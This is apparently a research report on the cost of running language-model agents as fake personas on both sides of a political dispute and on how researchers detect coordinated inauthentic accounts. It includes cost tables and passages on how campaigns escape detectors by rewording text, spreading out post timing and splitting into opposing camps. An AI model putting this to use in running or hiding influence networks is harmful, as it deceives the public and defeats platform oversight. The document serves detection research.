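New accounts are cheap, and they cost the same whether a person or a language model writes the posts. Most platforms send a code to a phone number before letting someone register, and a grey market sells access to numbers for receiving these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices. In the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) describes a Russian network of 968 X accounts with AI-made profiles, which the American government exposed that year. Verifying all of them at the American average would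 cost about $250.

That price covers only registration, which sometimes fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If only a fifth of attempts succeed, each working account costs five times the listed price. IntelEye reported even worse results with the accounts it bought. Platforms may also ban the network address behind a failed registration, so the operator needs a supply of addresses.

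Building an audience takes longer than writing the posts. One of the Russian operation's left-leaning personas, @wokeluisa, posted about 2,000 tweets in a year and finished with more than 55,000 followers. At Musser's average cost per tweet, writing them would have cost under $900. A model could write them for far less, but it would not shorten the year spent gaining followers. Those followers would also be of little use to a persona arguing the other side.

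Some operators now automate the wait before an account is ready to use. Anthropic describes a commercial platform, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, that managed about 1,000 X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. Its software made each account look real for a period before the operators used it, and kept renewing the accounts' network addresses. Operators who automate this work still have to pay for the addresses, and they lose everything they put into an account if the platform removes it early.

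Finally, keeping the two sets of personas apart takes work, which offsets part of the saving from running them together. The Uncle Spam operators skipped this work by writing for both camps in a single session, and OpenAI detected this.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator already runs one side of an American debate and wants to add another of the same size, with 100 accounts that post a total of 500 times a day. This would take ten writers at the Internet Research Agency's leaked 2014 targets of ten accounts and 50 tweets a day per employee. The first version of this example uses ten human writers, and the second uses agents.

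The writers earn $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's range, and work eight hours a day. Each version employs one supervisor, who earns $9.53 an hour, the top of the range. The example assumes that the writers spend ten paid days learning about the new community, while the supervisor spends a week on new personas and tests for the agents. The campaign then lasts 180 working days.

An agent has to read the conversation and the persona's earlier posts before it writes, so it processes far more text than Musser allowed for. The example assumes 10,000 tokens per post. Musser gives a 2023 price of $60 per million tokens for GPT-4, and says that GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, cost a thirtieth as much. At those prices, an agent's post would have cost two cents with GPT-3.5 and 60 cents with GPT-4, which is more than Musser's average for a human. The example uses two cents, which is probably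 too high because text of that quality has become much cheaper since 2023.

The example uses the average American price and the lower success rate, so each working account costs $1.24. The estimate of how long accounts last comes from *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, for which Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement and checked five weeks later how many of the accounts behind it were gone. On average, platforms had removed 50.4% of them, which implies an average lifespan of about 50 days if accounts disappear at a constant rate. The price of network addresses, ten cents per account per day, is a guess.

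| Daily cost of the second side | People write | Agents write |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, spread over the campaign | $24 | $2 |
| Replacement accounts | $2 | $2 |
| Network addresses | $10 | $10 |
| Content | $438 | $10 |
| Supervision | $76 | $76 |
| Total | About $550 | About $100 |

With human staff, writers' wages make up four-fifths of the cost. Using agents removes nearly all of that expense, which makes the second side about 80% cheaper. Supervision is then by far the largest cost. If the first side's supervisor can oversee both sides, the second side costs only about $25 a day, half of it for accounts and addresses.

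That last figure assumes the operator trusts the agents enough not to check every post. If a person approved each one, working six times as fast as they could write and finding three-quarters of drafts usable, the work would take nearly 18 hours a day and the total would rise to about $200. Some operators do have people approve content. According to Anthropic, the People's Mojahedin operation still had a committee for this.

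The example also leaves out rent, equipment and managers, which were large expenses for the Russian agency. If half of its spending went on things other than pay, as the 2014 report suggests, a human second side could cost around twice as much as the table shows. An agent system needs less office space, so the real cost gap may be wider.

### When lifespan starts to matter

In the table, account lifespan hardly affects the result. In the experiment, 82% of accounts on X had been removed after five weeks, which implies a lifespan of about 20 days. That would raise the cost of replacement accounts only from $2 to $6 a day. Replacements would cost as much as the supervisor only if accounts lasted less than two days.

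This changes if each persona needs 90 days of ordinary posting before anyone takes it seriously. An agent can do the posting for 20 cents a day, including the network address, but platforms will remove many accounts before the 90 days are up, and the operator pays for those too. The table below gives the daily cost of keeping 100 personas in service, assuming that platforms remove accounts at a constant rate.

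| Average lifespan | Share that survives 90 days | Daily cost, new accounts | Daily cost, 90-day accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 41% | $1 | $32 |
| 50 days | 17% | $2 | $116 |
| 25 days | 3% | $5 | $893 |

Halving the lifespan from 50 days to 25 now makes the accounts almost eight times as expensive, because the operator needs replacements twice as often and far fewer of them survive long enough to be useful. Halving the lifespan would only double the cost if the price of a replacement stayed the same. At 25 days, an agent-run second side would spend more on accounts alone than the human team spends on everything in the first table.

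The constant removal rate is a strong assumption. Platforms may catch most fake accounts in their first days and leave the rest alone for years, in which case aged accounts would cost less than estimated here. The accounts in the experiment delivered bulk likes and comments, so carefully run personas might last longer. No single lifespan fits every platform, because removal rates varied from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, a Russian network.

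A second side may shorten the lifespan of accounts on both sides if it gives investigators another way into the network. Suppose the average falls from 50 days to 40. Keeping 100 aged accounts on each side then costs about $199 a day per side, up from $116. Adding the second side therefore adds about $282 a day in account costs, $199 for its own accounts and $83 more for the first side's. That is well over twice the $116 it would add if lifespans stayed at 50 days. An operator with valuable personas on one side has a reason not to run the other, even if the text is free.

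### Cheap posts without an audience

A fair objection is that producing posts more cheaply saves an operator nothing if nobody reads them, and much of the evidence suggests that few people do. Anthropic found that most of the content from the influence operations it disrupted drew little or no authentic engagement. CyberScoop reports that posts sharing articles from Doppelganger, a Russian operation, typically got a handful of views each, although the operation had many accounts. Lawfare describes an American military campaign with fake personas that also drew almost no engagement and embarrassed the Pentagon when researchers exposed it.

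The objection is right about influence but only partly right about money. An operator who would have paid for the posts anyway does save money, and some operators have reasons to pay for posts that fail. A contractor may charge by volume, and employees with a daily quota have to fill it. Musser points out that propagandists find it very hard to measure their effect on opinions, so they may keep paying for output because they can count it. He adds that this difficulty could also slow the adoption of AI, since an office that cannot show results is under little pressure to cut costs.

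Because agents are cheaper, an operator can also afford more failed attempts. Running the second side for a month costs about $16,500 with human writers and $3,000 with agents, based on the totals in the first table. If each attempt lasts a month and one in 50 finds an audience, each success costs $825,000 with people and $150,000 with agents. But if the public isn't interested in what the personas post, the chance of success is close to zero and a lower price per attempt doesn't help. The calculation also assumes that new accounts are enough. If success depends on personas that people already know, each failure uses up personas that took months to build.

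Recent behaviour on X suggests that operators there do not consider text scarce. According to Cyber Security News, the Russian and Chinese operators that Two Six Technologies tracks posted half as much but improved the quality of their posts. If a lack of text had been limiting them, they would have used language models to post more. They seem to be protecting their existing accounts, though they may also have cut back simply because heavy posting had attracted attention.

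## How coordination is detected, and what a second side does to the methods

The cost of running a second side depends heavily on how long its accounts last, which depends on how easily investigators can find them. Most public research on detection looks for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. This approach suits campaigns in which every persona pushes the same position. When one operator argues both sides, the two sets of personas have little in common, so the same methods tend to find two networks without any sign that they are connected.

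### From shared posts to clusters

The usual tool is a similarity network, a graph that links two accounts when their actions are more alike than chance would produce. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described a general way to build one that needs no prior examples of fake accounts:

1. Choose something that independent people would seldom do alike, such as reposting the same obscure posts. List each account against the items it shared (posts, links, hashtags or images), and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
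2. Weight the items, so that rare ones count for more.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest links, often the top 0.5% or 1%.
5. Read off the clusters, which are the groups of accounts that are still connected.

A common weight for item *i* in the list of account *a* is

*w<sub>ai</sub>* = *n<sub>ai</sub>* × ln(*N* / *d<sub>i</sub>*)

where *n<sub>ai</sub>* is the number of times the account shared the item, *N* is the number of accounts in the data and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of accounts that shared the item. An item that everyone shared has a weight of zero. The cosine similarity of accounts *a* and *b* is then

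cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>ai</sub>* *w<sub>bi</sub>* / (√(Σ*<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>ai</sub>*²) × √(Σ*<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>bi</sub>*²))

The similarity score is 0 if the accounts have no shared items in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions. The division keeps very active accounts from looking similar to everyone just because they share so much.

Pacheco and colleagues used this method on 11,669 Twitter accounts that discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war. They compared which tweets the accounts had retweeted, ignored accounts with fewer than ten retweets, and kept the strongest 0.5% of links. One remaining cluster spread messages in favour of the White Helmets, and another spread messages against them.

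A study of the 2019 Hong Kong protests looked for coordinated accounts by comparing the images they posted. Twitter gives every upload a new address, so the study matched images by colour, which also caught cropped or brightened copies. Of 2,945 accounts, 315 fell into three clusters, one for the protests and two against.

The clusters split by side in both cases, and the method does not show whether opposing clusters had the same operator. When Pacheco and colleagues combined retweets with shared links in the White Helmets data, they again got separate clusters, which they interpreted as independent campaigns. One operator with two sets of personas could have produced the same clusters.

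### Adding time to the comparison

Many people share the same news article, but few repeatedly share the same articles within seconds of one another. Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues used this pattern in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media* to find Facebook pages and groups that coordinated before Italy's 2018 general election and the 2019 European election.

One study of coordinated link sharing used its own data to set the threshold for "near-simultaneous" shares. The threshold was based on the 10% of links with the shortest gap between the first and second share, and equaled the median time those links took to reach half of their total shares. Pages and groups that repeatedly shared the same links within that time of each other counted as coordinated. This method found 24 networks in 2018 and 92 in 2019, and 73 of the 116 had only two members.

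In the 2018 election, 39% of the coordinated shares led to websites on fact-checkers' blacklists, compared with 5% of other shares. In 2019 the figures were 4.9% and 4.5%, so fast, repeated sharing barely indicated a bad source. It was still associated with problematic pages and groups that year, when 6.8% of the coordinated ones were on a separate list of problematic Facebook pages, compared with 0.3% of the rest.

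The choice of time window strongly affects which campaigns are detected and how many real users are caught with them. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (*Setting the clock*, 2026) tried windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 campaigns whose accounts were already known. When short windows revealed a cluster dominated by campaign accounts, it usually contained few other people. But for campaigns from Armenia and Venezuela, the shortest windows almost never revealed such clusters. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but also drew in real users who had reposted the same content during the day.

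An operator's two sides may work at different speeds. If one side reposts breaking news within a minute and the other comments on it all evening, a short time window could reveal only the fast side. A researcher can reduce this risk by trying several windows, but doing so produces more false alarms.

### How well similarity identifies known operations

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested five kinds of similarity on 49 million tweets. The tweets came from accounts that Twitter had tied to operations from places such as China, Iran and Russia, and from real users who discussed the same topics at the same time.

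Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the accounts have in common | AUC with settings from earlier research | AUC with the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the same pages | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Retweets of the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
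| The same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Very quick retweets of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar wording | 0.47 | 0.52 |

Even the best of these was weak, and similar wording was barely better than guessing. Luceri and colleagues raised the average AUC to 0.83 by combining all five networks and ranking accounts by centrality instead of by their strongest single link. Centrality is high when an account has links to many others that are themselves well connected, so an account that somewhat resembles hundreds of others ranks as more suspicious than one that closely resembles only one other.

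The researchers did better still by training a classifier on accounts with known labels. Its AUC averaged 0.94, and its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belonged to an operation, was 0.96. The classifier learned from other accounts in the same operations, an advantage that an investigator facing a new operation would not have.

### Replies, and records only platforms hold

Detectors can also find coordinated accounts by looking at whom they talk to. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021) started from 335 accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian trolls and looked for others that behaved like them. Its detector uses nine features, including an account's age and how often it replies to known trolls, comments in the same threads as they do, or submits posts with the same titles.

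The best version scored 97.8% on accounts with known labels, measured by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of troll accounts that the detector finds). Saeed and colleagues then ran it on 53,763 accounts that had interacted with the known trolls, and it flagged 1,248. They found at least one supporting sign for 66% of those: Reddit had since suspended the account, the account had deleted some of its posts, or it had the same creation date as a known troll. These signs vary in strength, since ordinary people also delete posts.

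Reply patterns are promising for detecting two-sided operations because a reply links two accounts whatever they say. An operator who stages an argument therefore creates links between the sides, while shared articles link accounts only within a side. But staged replies may be too rare to rely on. Saeed and colleagues found only 49 cases in which one known troll replied to another's comment, out of roughly 7,000 comments. Arif and colleagues, who studied Russian personas on both sides of the Black Lives Matter dispute, found no direct exchanges between the sides. The method would have had many more replies to analyze in China's Sneer Review operation, whose operators wrote both posts and replies.

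Login records are more direct. *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of nine online discussion communities, used the IP address behind each comment to find people who ran several accounts. The rule it found most reliable was to link accounts that had posted from the same address, in the same discussion and close together in time, at least three times. This rule identified 1,623 groups containing 3,656 accounts.

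Platforms also hold device identifiers and the phone numbers and email addresses used to register accounts. These records do not depend on opinions, so they can link a supporter to an opponent as easily as they link two supporters. The exact rule from *An Army of Me* would still miss an operator who keeps the sides in separate discussions, because it requires the accounts to post in the same discussion.

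### Eight personas and one operator

Suppose one operator runs eight personas in a dispute over a reservoir. P1 to P4 support the reservoir, and C1 to C4 oppose it. A researcher has data on 10,000 accounts. Half of them, including all eight personas, shared the council's announcement of the plan. The personas also shared the partisan articles in the table. Ten accounts in the data shared each article.

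| Account | Shared by half of all accounts | Shared by ten accounts each |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Council announcement | Articles 1 and 2 |
| P2 | Council announcement | Articles 1 and 2 |
| P3 | Council announcement | Articles 2 and 3 |
| P4 | Council announcement | Articles 1 and 3 |
| C1 | Council announcement | Articles 4 and 5 |
| C2 | Council announcement | Articles 4 and 5 |
| C3 | Council announcement | Articles 5 and 6 |
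| C4 | Council announcement | Articles 4 and 6 |

The announcement has a weight of ln(10,000/5,000), or 0.69, and each article has a weight of ln(10,000/10), or 6.91. P1 and P2 shared exactly the same items, so their similarity is 1. P1 and P3 have the announcement and one article in common, which gives

(0.69² + 6.91²) / (0.69² + 2 × 6.91²) ≈ 0.50

P1 and C1 have only the announcement in common:

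0.69² / (0.69² + 2 × 6.91²) ≈ 0.005

Every pair on the same side scores at least 0.50, and every pair on opposite sides scores 0.005. A researcher who keeps only links above 0.1 therefore gets two clusters of four personas, along with some of the real people who shared the same articles, and each cluster looks like a few neighbours who read the same things.

The weights caused most of the separation between the sides. If every item counted equally, P1 and C1 would score 0.33. But dropping the weights wouldn't solve the problem, because the announcement would then link each persona to thousands of real people who had read the same news.

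A researcher should instead look for rare items that appear on both sides. Suppose P1 and C1 both post an unusual picture of the valley that only eight other accounts have used, and their similarity rises from 0.005 to 0.34. This link joins all eight personas into one cluster if the cut-off is 0.3, but the two sides stay separate if it is 0.4. The conclusion that one operator ran both sides would then depend on a single picture and an arbitrary cut-off, so the researcher would need other evidence.

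### What could join the two clusters

Evidence that has little to do with opinions, such as a shared handle, is the most useful for linking opposing clusters of accounts. Twitter users can change their handles, or public names, and Pacheco and colleagues looked for handles that had passed between accounts. They found six accounts that had used seven handles among them, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. Some of the accounts repeatedly switched sides. They appeared to be running fake fundraising campaigns to take money from both camps.

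A network based on shared articles might have split those accounts into two clusters, or moved them between clusters as they changed sides. The handles linked the accounts because two strangers are unlikely to pass the same names back and forth. An investigator looking at the reservoir personas could check several other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What would suggest one operator | Innocent or misleading explanation |
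|---|---|---|
| Creation dates | Personas from both sides date from the same few days | A dealer registered the accounts in bulk and sold them to different customers |
| Schedules | Both sides start, pause and stop at the same times | People in one town keep similar hours |
| Hosting | Websites for and against the plan share a server | Cheap hosting companies serve many unrelated customers |
| Arguments | The same few personas keep meeting in new threads | Real opponents in a small town often argue with each other |
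| Logins and registration | One device or phone number serves both sides | A household, office or account seller shares it |

In the French LKM case, shared hosting and near-simultaneous articles helped Anthropic connect dozens of fake news websites. Shared devices and registration records would usually be stronger evidence, even though separate operations can use the same suppliers.

Coincidences become a serious problem when a researcher searches many clusters for matches. A thousand clusters make 499,500 possible pairs. If two unrelated clusters have a one in 10,000 chance of matching on creation dates, the search will still produce about 50 false matches. Adding a second signal with the same error rate would reduce that to almost none, but only if the two signals are independent. Creation dates and phone numbers are not independent when both come from the same dealer.

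Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, but between countries rather than sides of a debate. An earlier study had reported that thirteen states' operations were interacting strategically. In data on 26 campaigns, Pantè and colleagues also saw apparent links at first. For example, retweets and replies seemed to connect accounts from an Egyptian and Emirati operation to a Qatari one.

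The apparent links disappeared when the comparison included a control group of real users who had discussed the same subjects at the same time. Across 197 tests, the operations' accounts were never significantly more connected than the real users. For the Egyptian, Emirati and Qatari accounts, the probability of a difference at least as large arising by chance was 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. This removes the evidence that the states worked together, though it does not prove that they worked separately.

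Before deciding that two opposing clusters have one operator, an investigator should compare the links between them with the links between groups of real opponents. Real supporters and opponents of a reservoir, for example, live in the same place, react to the same announcements and reply to one another, so their accounts can be linked without sharing an operator.

### Real groups that look coordinated

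Ordinary campaigns coordinate too, so finding coordination does not prove that the accounts are fake. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that its labels for accounts in Britain's 2019 election show only coordinated behaviour, because the data could not establish whether the accounts were authentic.

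Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, measured how often a detector fails to distinguish disinformation campaigns from legitimate groups. They used 166 million tweets from ten state-linked campaigns and four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users. For each campaign and group, they built networks of shared activity and gave a classifier statistics such as the number of links and the size of the largest cluster.

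The classifier had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.88 on campaigns and groups that were not in its training data. It flagged most of the campaigns' activity, but two in five of its flags were for legitimate groups. Precision fell to 0.28 when Vargas and colleagues trained the classifier on fewer campaigns and made legitimate groups nine times as common as campaigns, instead of three times.

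Major events explain some of the days with the most frequent errors. The classifier often wrongly flagged Congress around the 2019 State of the Union address and the declaration of a national emergency, and the UK Parliament around Remembrance Sunday. But seven of the ten worst days had no clear trigger and relatively little coordinated activity, so ignoring major events would not solve the problem.

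None of the four groups consisted of activists. Activists probably coordinate more than security researchers do, so they might trigger more false alarms, but this study did not test that. Pacheco and colleagues found a likely false alarm of this kind. Their largest cluster on one day in October 2018 contained 404 accounts that had posted identical sequences of hashtags through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. If the users had signed up knowingly, they were real people taking part in an ordinary campaign for gun control.

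A researcher can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. Luceri and colleagues found a centrality cut-off that gave precision above 99% on their data, although it missed more campaign accounts. But precision also depends on how common fake accounts are, and about 6% of the accounts in their data belonged to an operation. Suppose a detector finds 70% of fake accounts and wrongly flags one real account in 500. In a group of 100,000 accounts with 6% fakes, it flags about 4,200 fake accounts and 190 real ones, so its precision is 96%. If only one account in 1,000 is fake, it flags about 70 fake accounts and 200 real ones, and its precision falls to 26%.

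Vargas and colleagues therefore presented their classifier as a source of evidence for human analysts and said it was not ready for large-scale use. Human review matters even more with a two-sided operation, because each set of personas is mixed in with real partisans who share the same articles. In the reservoir example, at least seven of the ten accounts that shared each article belonged to other people. Any of them who shared enough of the same articles as the personas would end up in the personas' clusters.

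### Detectors that learn one campaign

A classifier trained on a few campaigns partly learns those operators' habits, so it can do much worse when the operator changes. In the same study, Vargas and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of 0.98 when tested on later activity by the campaigns it was trained on, but 0.71 on unseen campaigns. The campaigns differed in what they coordinated. One in Saudi Arabia relied on posting identical tweets for most of 2018 and then stopped, while a Turkish one used a steady mix of tactics.

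TrollMagnifier has the same problem, since it is trained on a single set of Russian trolls and counts interactions with them. It is useful for finding the rest of an operation that Reddit has partly uncovered, but it cannot find an unrelated operation whose members never interact with the known trolls. It may also miss the hidden side of a two-sided operation if that side's personas post in different communities.

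A second side could also change the statistics a classifier relies on. Vargas and colleagues used the size of the largest connected group as one of their features. If an operator splits 200 accounts evenly between two unconnected sides, the largest group has at most 100 members. A classifier trained only on one-sided campaigns might misclassify the accounts as two smaller communities, or as one community whose members happen to disagree.

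More varied training data should help. The F1 score for unseen campaigns rose from 0.40 to 0.71 when the training set grew from two campaigns to five, although the larger set also contained a smaller proportion of legitimate activity, which made the task easier. Luceri and colleagues found that a classifier trained on earlier years could identify accounts that became active later with near-perfect precision, but many of those accounts came from countries whose operations were already in the training data. Methods that need no labels, such as that of Pacheco and colleagues, don't learn a particular operator's habits, but a person still has to decide which behaviour counts as suspicious.

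Another option is to judge accounts one at a time. *Beyond Content* (2026) notes that methods for finding groups depend on similarity, shared links, interaction or synchrony between accounts. A detector that recognises how an individual persona behaves could find members of both sides without any link between the two, but it would not show whether the same operator ran them.

### When only one side comes down

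The two sides of an operation may not be equally easy to detect. Luceri and colleagues found that accounts within one operation often used different tactics, with little overlap between the groups using each tactic. Their network of shared links covered 94% of the known Russian accounts, while the one based on shared retweets covered only 59%. If one side mostly posted links and the other mostly retweeted, a detector based on either behaviour alone would find one side much more easily than the other.

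Ranking accounts by centrality can make the imbalance worse. The usual version, which Luceri and colleagues used, takes its scores from the most strongly connected part of the network. Suppose four personas who support the reservoir are all linked to one another, three who oppose it are also all linked to one another, and there are no links between the groups. The four supporters share the entire score and the three opponents get zero. Real networks usually have some links between groups, which weakens this effect. A researcher can avoid it by ranking accounts separately within each cluster.

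Detectors can also wrongly flag real people as coordinated more often when they hold certain political perspectives. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) found this in *TeleTwin* when they tested a detector that compares the meaning of messages on Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran.

If an operator runs 100 personas on each side and the platform removes 90 from one and 30 from the other, three-quarters of the removed accounts come from one camp. People in that camp could reasonably suspect bias, even if every removed account was fake. The takedown also leaves 10 personas on one side and 70 on the other, so an operation that was balanced now favours one position.

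The platform still has good reason to remove identified fake accounts, because keeping them up for balance would mean tolerating deception. It could briefly postpone a takedown while it searches logins, registration records and posts for a second side. It could also publish how many accounts it removed from each side, and measure how often it wrongly flags real supporters of each. The personas keep posting during a delay, so waiting makes more sense for a small network with little audience than for one that is about to call for street protests.

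### A test that nobody seems to have run

No researcher seems to have published a test of coordination detection on networks labelled as two-sided. Luceri and colleagues combined all of a country's campaigns and asked only whether each account belonged to an operation. Their Russian accounts may well have included both left-wing and right-wing personas, so the good results suggest that a detector can catch fake accounts on both sides of a dispute. The results do not show whether it would link the left-wing accounts to the right-wing ones or catch both at the same rate.

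Other studies also leave the question open. Saeed and colleagues did not label the Reddit trolls by political side, and Pantè and colleagues looked for links between states. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied coordination in a simulation with language model agents, but all of the operation's agents promoted the same candidate.

The data for a first test already exist, because Linvill and Warren separated the Internet Research Agency's left-wing accounts from its right-wing ones. A researcher could mix the agency's tweets with those of real partisans from both camps, hide the labels, and measure how many fake accounts a detector finds on each side. A second test could check whether any method links the two Russian groups more strongly than it links two equally large groups of real opponents. Platforms now share less data,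 so these old accounts may be the best material available. But people wrote their posts, so a good result would be only weak evidence that the method works on agents.

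## Whether detection still works against language model agents

Most of the evidence on detecting agents comes from a handful of simulations and one real botnet, whose operator was careless. Researchers have also built detectors using human-run accounts, and these might work on agents. None of these studies tested whether a detector can connect two opposed camps to one operator, so any answer is an inference from what each detection signal depends on.

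### Early evidence: fox8 and BotSim

An operator's mistakes exposed the first well-studied botnet to use ChatGPT. When the model refused a request, the operator's software sometimes posted the refusal on Twitter. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for tweets containing the phrase "as an AI language model" and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, 76 seemed to belong to people who were sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer collected the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the botnet, which mainly promoted cryptocurrency, fox8.

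Tools that assess one account at a time did badly. Botometer, a bot detector that uses over 1,000 features of an account, missed nearly all of the bots. OpenAI's detector for AI-written text separated the bots from 1,140 human accounts with an F1 of 0.84, using a cut-off on the average score of each account's tweets. But when Yang and Menczer applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the errors came from very short tweets, such as "thank you", which scored above the cut-off.

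The botnet was much easier to detect as a group. The bots followed one another in unnaturally even numbers, and two bots were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had discussed AI. The three websites shared an IP address, and their owner had registered them within two days. Hosting evidence like this could have linked the accounts even if they had argued opposite positions. But Yang and Menczer had picked the accounts by their links to those websites, so the links were certain to stand out. They might never have noticed the botnet if its operator had filtered out the refusals.

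Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, avoided that problem by creating the bots themselves. They combined data on 1,907 real Reddit accounts with 1,000 simulated accounts, run by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, that spread false stories about two wars and American politics. They trained and tested 11 detectors on this dataset and on older ones. On the new dataset, one of the two detectors that relied mainly on text was right 67.6% of the time and the other 50.8%. Labeling every account human would have been right about 66% of the time. The detectors had been trained on examples of the new bots, so unfamiliarity does not explain the failure.

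Among detectors that also used the network of replies, the best reached 89.9% accuracy. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the real users had written everything before the simulation began. None of them replied to a bot, so a detector could learn to recognise bots by the absence of human replies. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links to imitate such replies, accuracy initially fell.

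*What Does the Bot Say?* found that existing detectors did significantly worse when a language model altered accounts' text and connections. But it also found that language models used as detectors, trained on only 1,000 labelled examples, beat the best earlier detectors by up to 9.1%.

### How agents coordinate without human direction

Orlando and colleagues studied how agents coordinate when nobody directs them. They simulated a social network of 50 agents, all run by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of the agents were operatives told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against. Over 50 rounds, the agents could post, comment, re-share and follow one another.

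Orlando and colleagues compared three levels of organisation, and ran each one three times:

1. The operatives had the same goal but did not know who their teammates were.
2. They also knew their teammates' names.
3. Every five rounds, they also reviewed their results and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

| Signal among the operatives | Common goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Simulated ordinary users |
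|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares that went to fellow operatives | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Comments that went to fellow operatives | 48% | 63% | 65% | Not applicable |
| Share of possible links between operatives that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% | Not applicable |
| Similarity in meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

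Operatives that knew their teammates' names coordinated nearly as much as those that planned together. The first column matters more for detection, because it shows that operatives that did not know who their teammates were still sent most of their re-shares to one another and wrote far more alike than ordinary users did. If real agents behave this way, an operator can't hide a network just by keeping its members ignorant of one another.

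The same model played the operatives and the ordinary users, so the model alone cannot explain why the operatives' posts were so similar. The operatives' shared orders might explain much of the similarity, since each ordinary user had its own profile. Orlando and colleagues didn't run a detector on the results, and 40 simulated users poorly represent the variety of a real platform.

All ten operatives in the simulation backed the same candidate, so only the ordinary users were split into opposing camps. If an operator instead put five operatives in each camp, the network they formed could depend on what the operator told them about one another. If each agent knew only about those on its own side, they would probably form two dense clusters with few links between them. If all ten knew about one another, they might re-share each other's posts across the dispute, forming a single visible network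 that would reveal the operator.

### Campaigns planted in real Telegram data

Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran detectors, first on real data with fake campaigns added to it. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, many of them about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A typical campaign added ten fake channels to this data. Each imitated the style of a real channel and had ten ordinary posts a day as cover for four that pushed a fictional claim, such as a story about an invented relief group that diverted aid convoys. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, wrote the posts, and none of them appeared on Telegram.

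They tested 20 versions of the campaign, which differed in wording, timing, size, links and intensity, and generated each version three times. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| What the detector looks for | Favourable conditions | Unfavourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53 when each channel rewords it |
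| Shared links | 1.00 when posts carry the same link | 0.48–0.51 without one |
| Posts within two minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 when channels post together | 0.42–0.54 when they don't |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for ten channels that reword a claim with distinctive names | 0.63 for five channels |
| Similar meaning, across English and Russian | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day |

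The first three detectors each worked until the campaign stopped leaving the trace they looked for, then did no better than guessing. This supports the claim by Schroeder and colleagues that agents can escape detectors built for copy-paste bots. Comparing the meaning of posts was far more robust, because ten channels that must all promote the same claim have to keep returning to it, however they phrase it. Translating half of the posts into Russian did not help the channels avoid detection.

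Quiet campaigns were harder to detect. Despite an AUC of 0.94, on average only one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. In the hardest version, catching eight of the ten campaign channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the 195 real ones. That is about 32 false alarms, or four for every campaign channel caught.

The errors also fell unevenly on the political camps. In that hardest version, the detector based on meaning wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones. During the June war between Iran and Israel, the detector based on wording wrongly flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli percentage is rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. Still, a platform's choice between these detectors would determine which camp was wrongly flagged more often.

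Splitting a campaign into two sides could make it harder to find. When channels reworded a claim and spread out their posts, the wording detector scored 0.88 with ten channels but only 0.63 with five. An operator who divided ten channels equally between two camps would have five on each side. The meaning detector still found five channels perfectly at four posts a day, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test a campaign this small that posted less often.

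They also did not include opposing campaigns. A detector that compares meaning might link the two sides of a dispute, because such tools often rate contradictory sentences about the same subject as similar. But it would then link real supporters and opponents too, so the link would be weak evidence of who ran the accounts.

### Why detection failed inside the simulation

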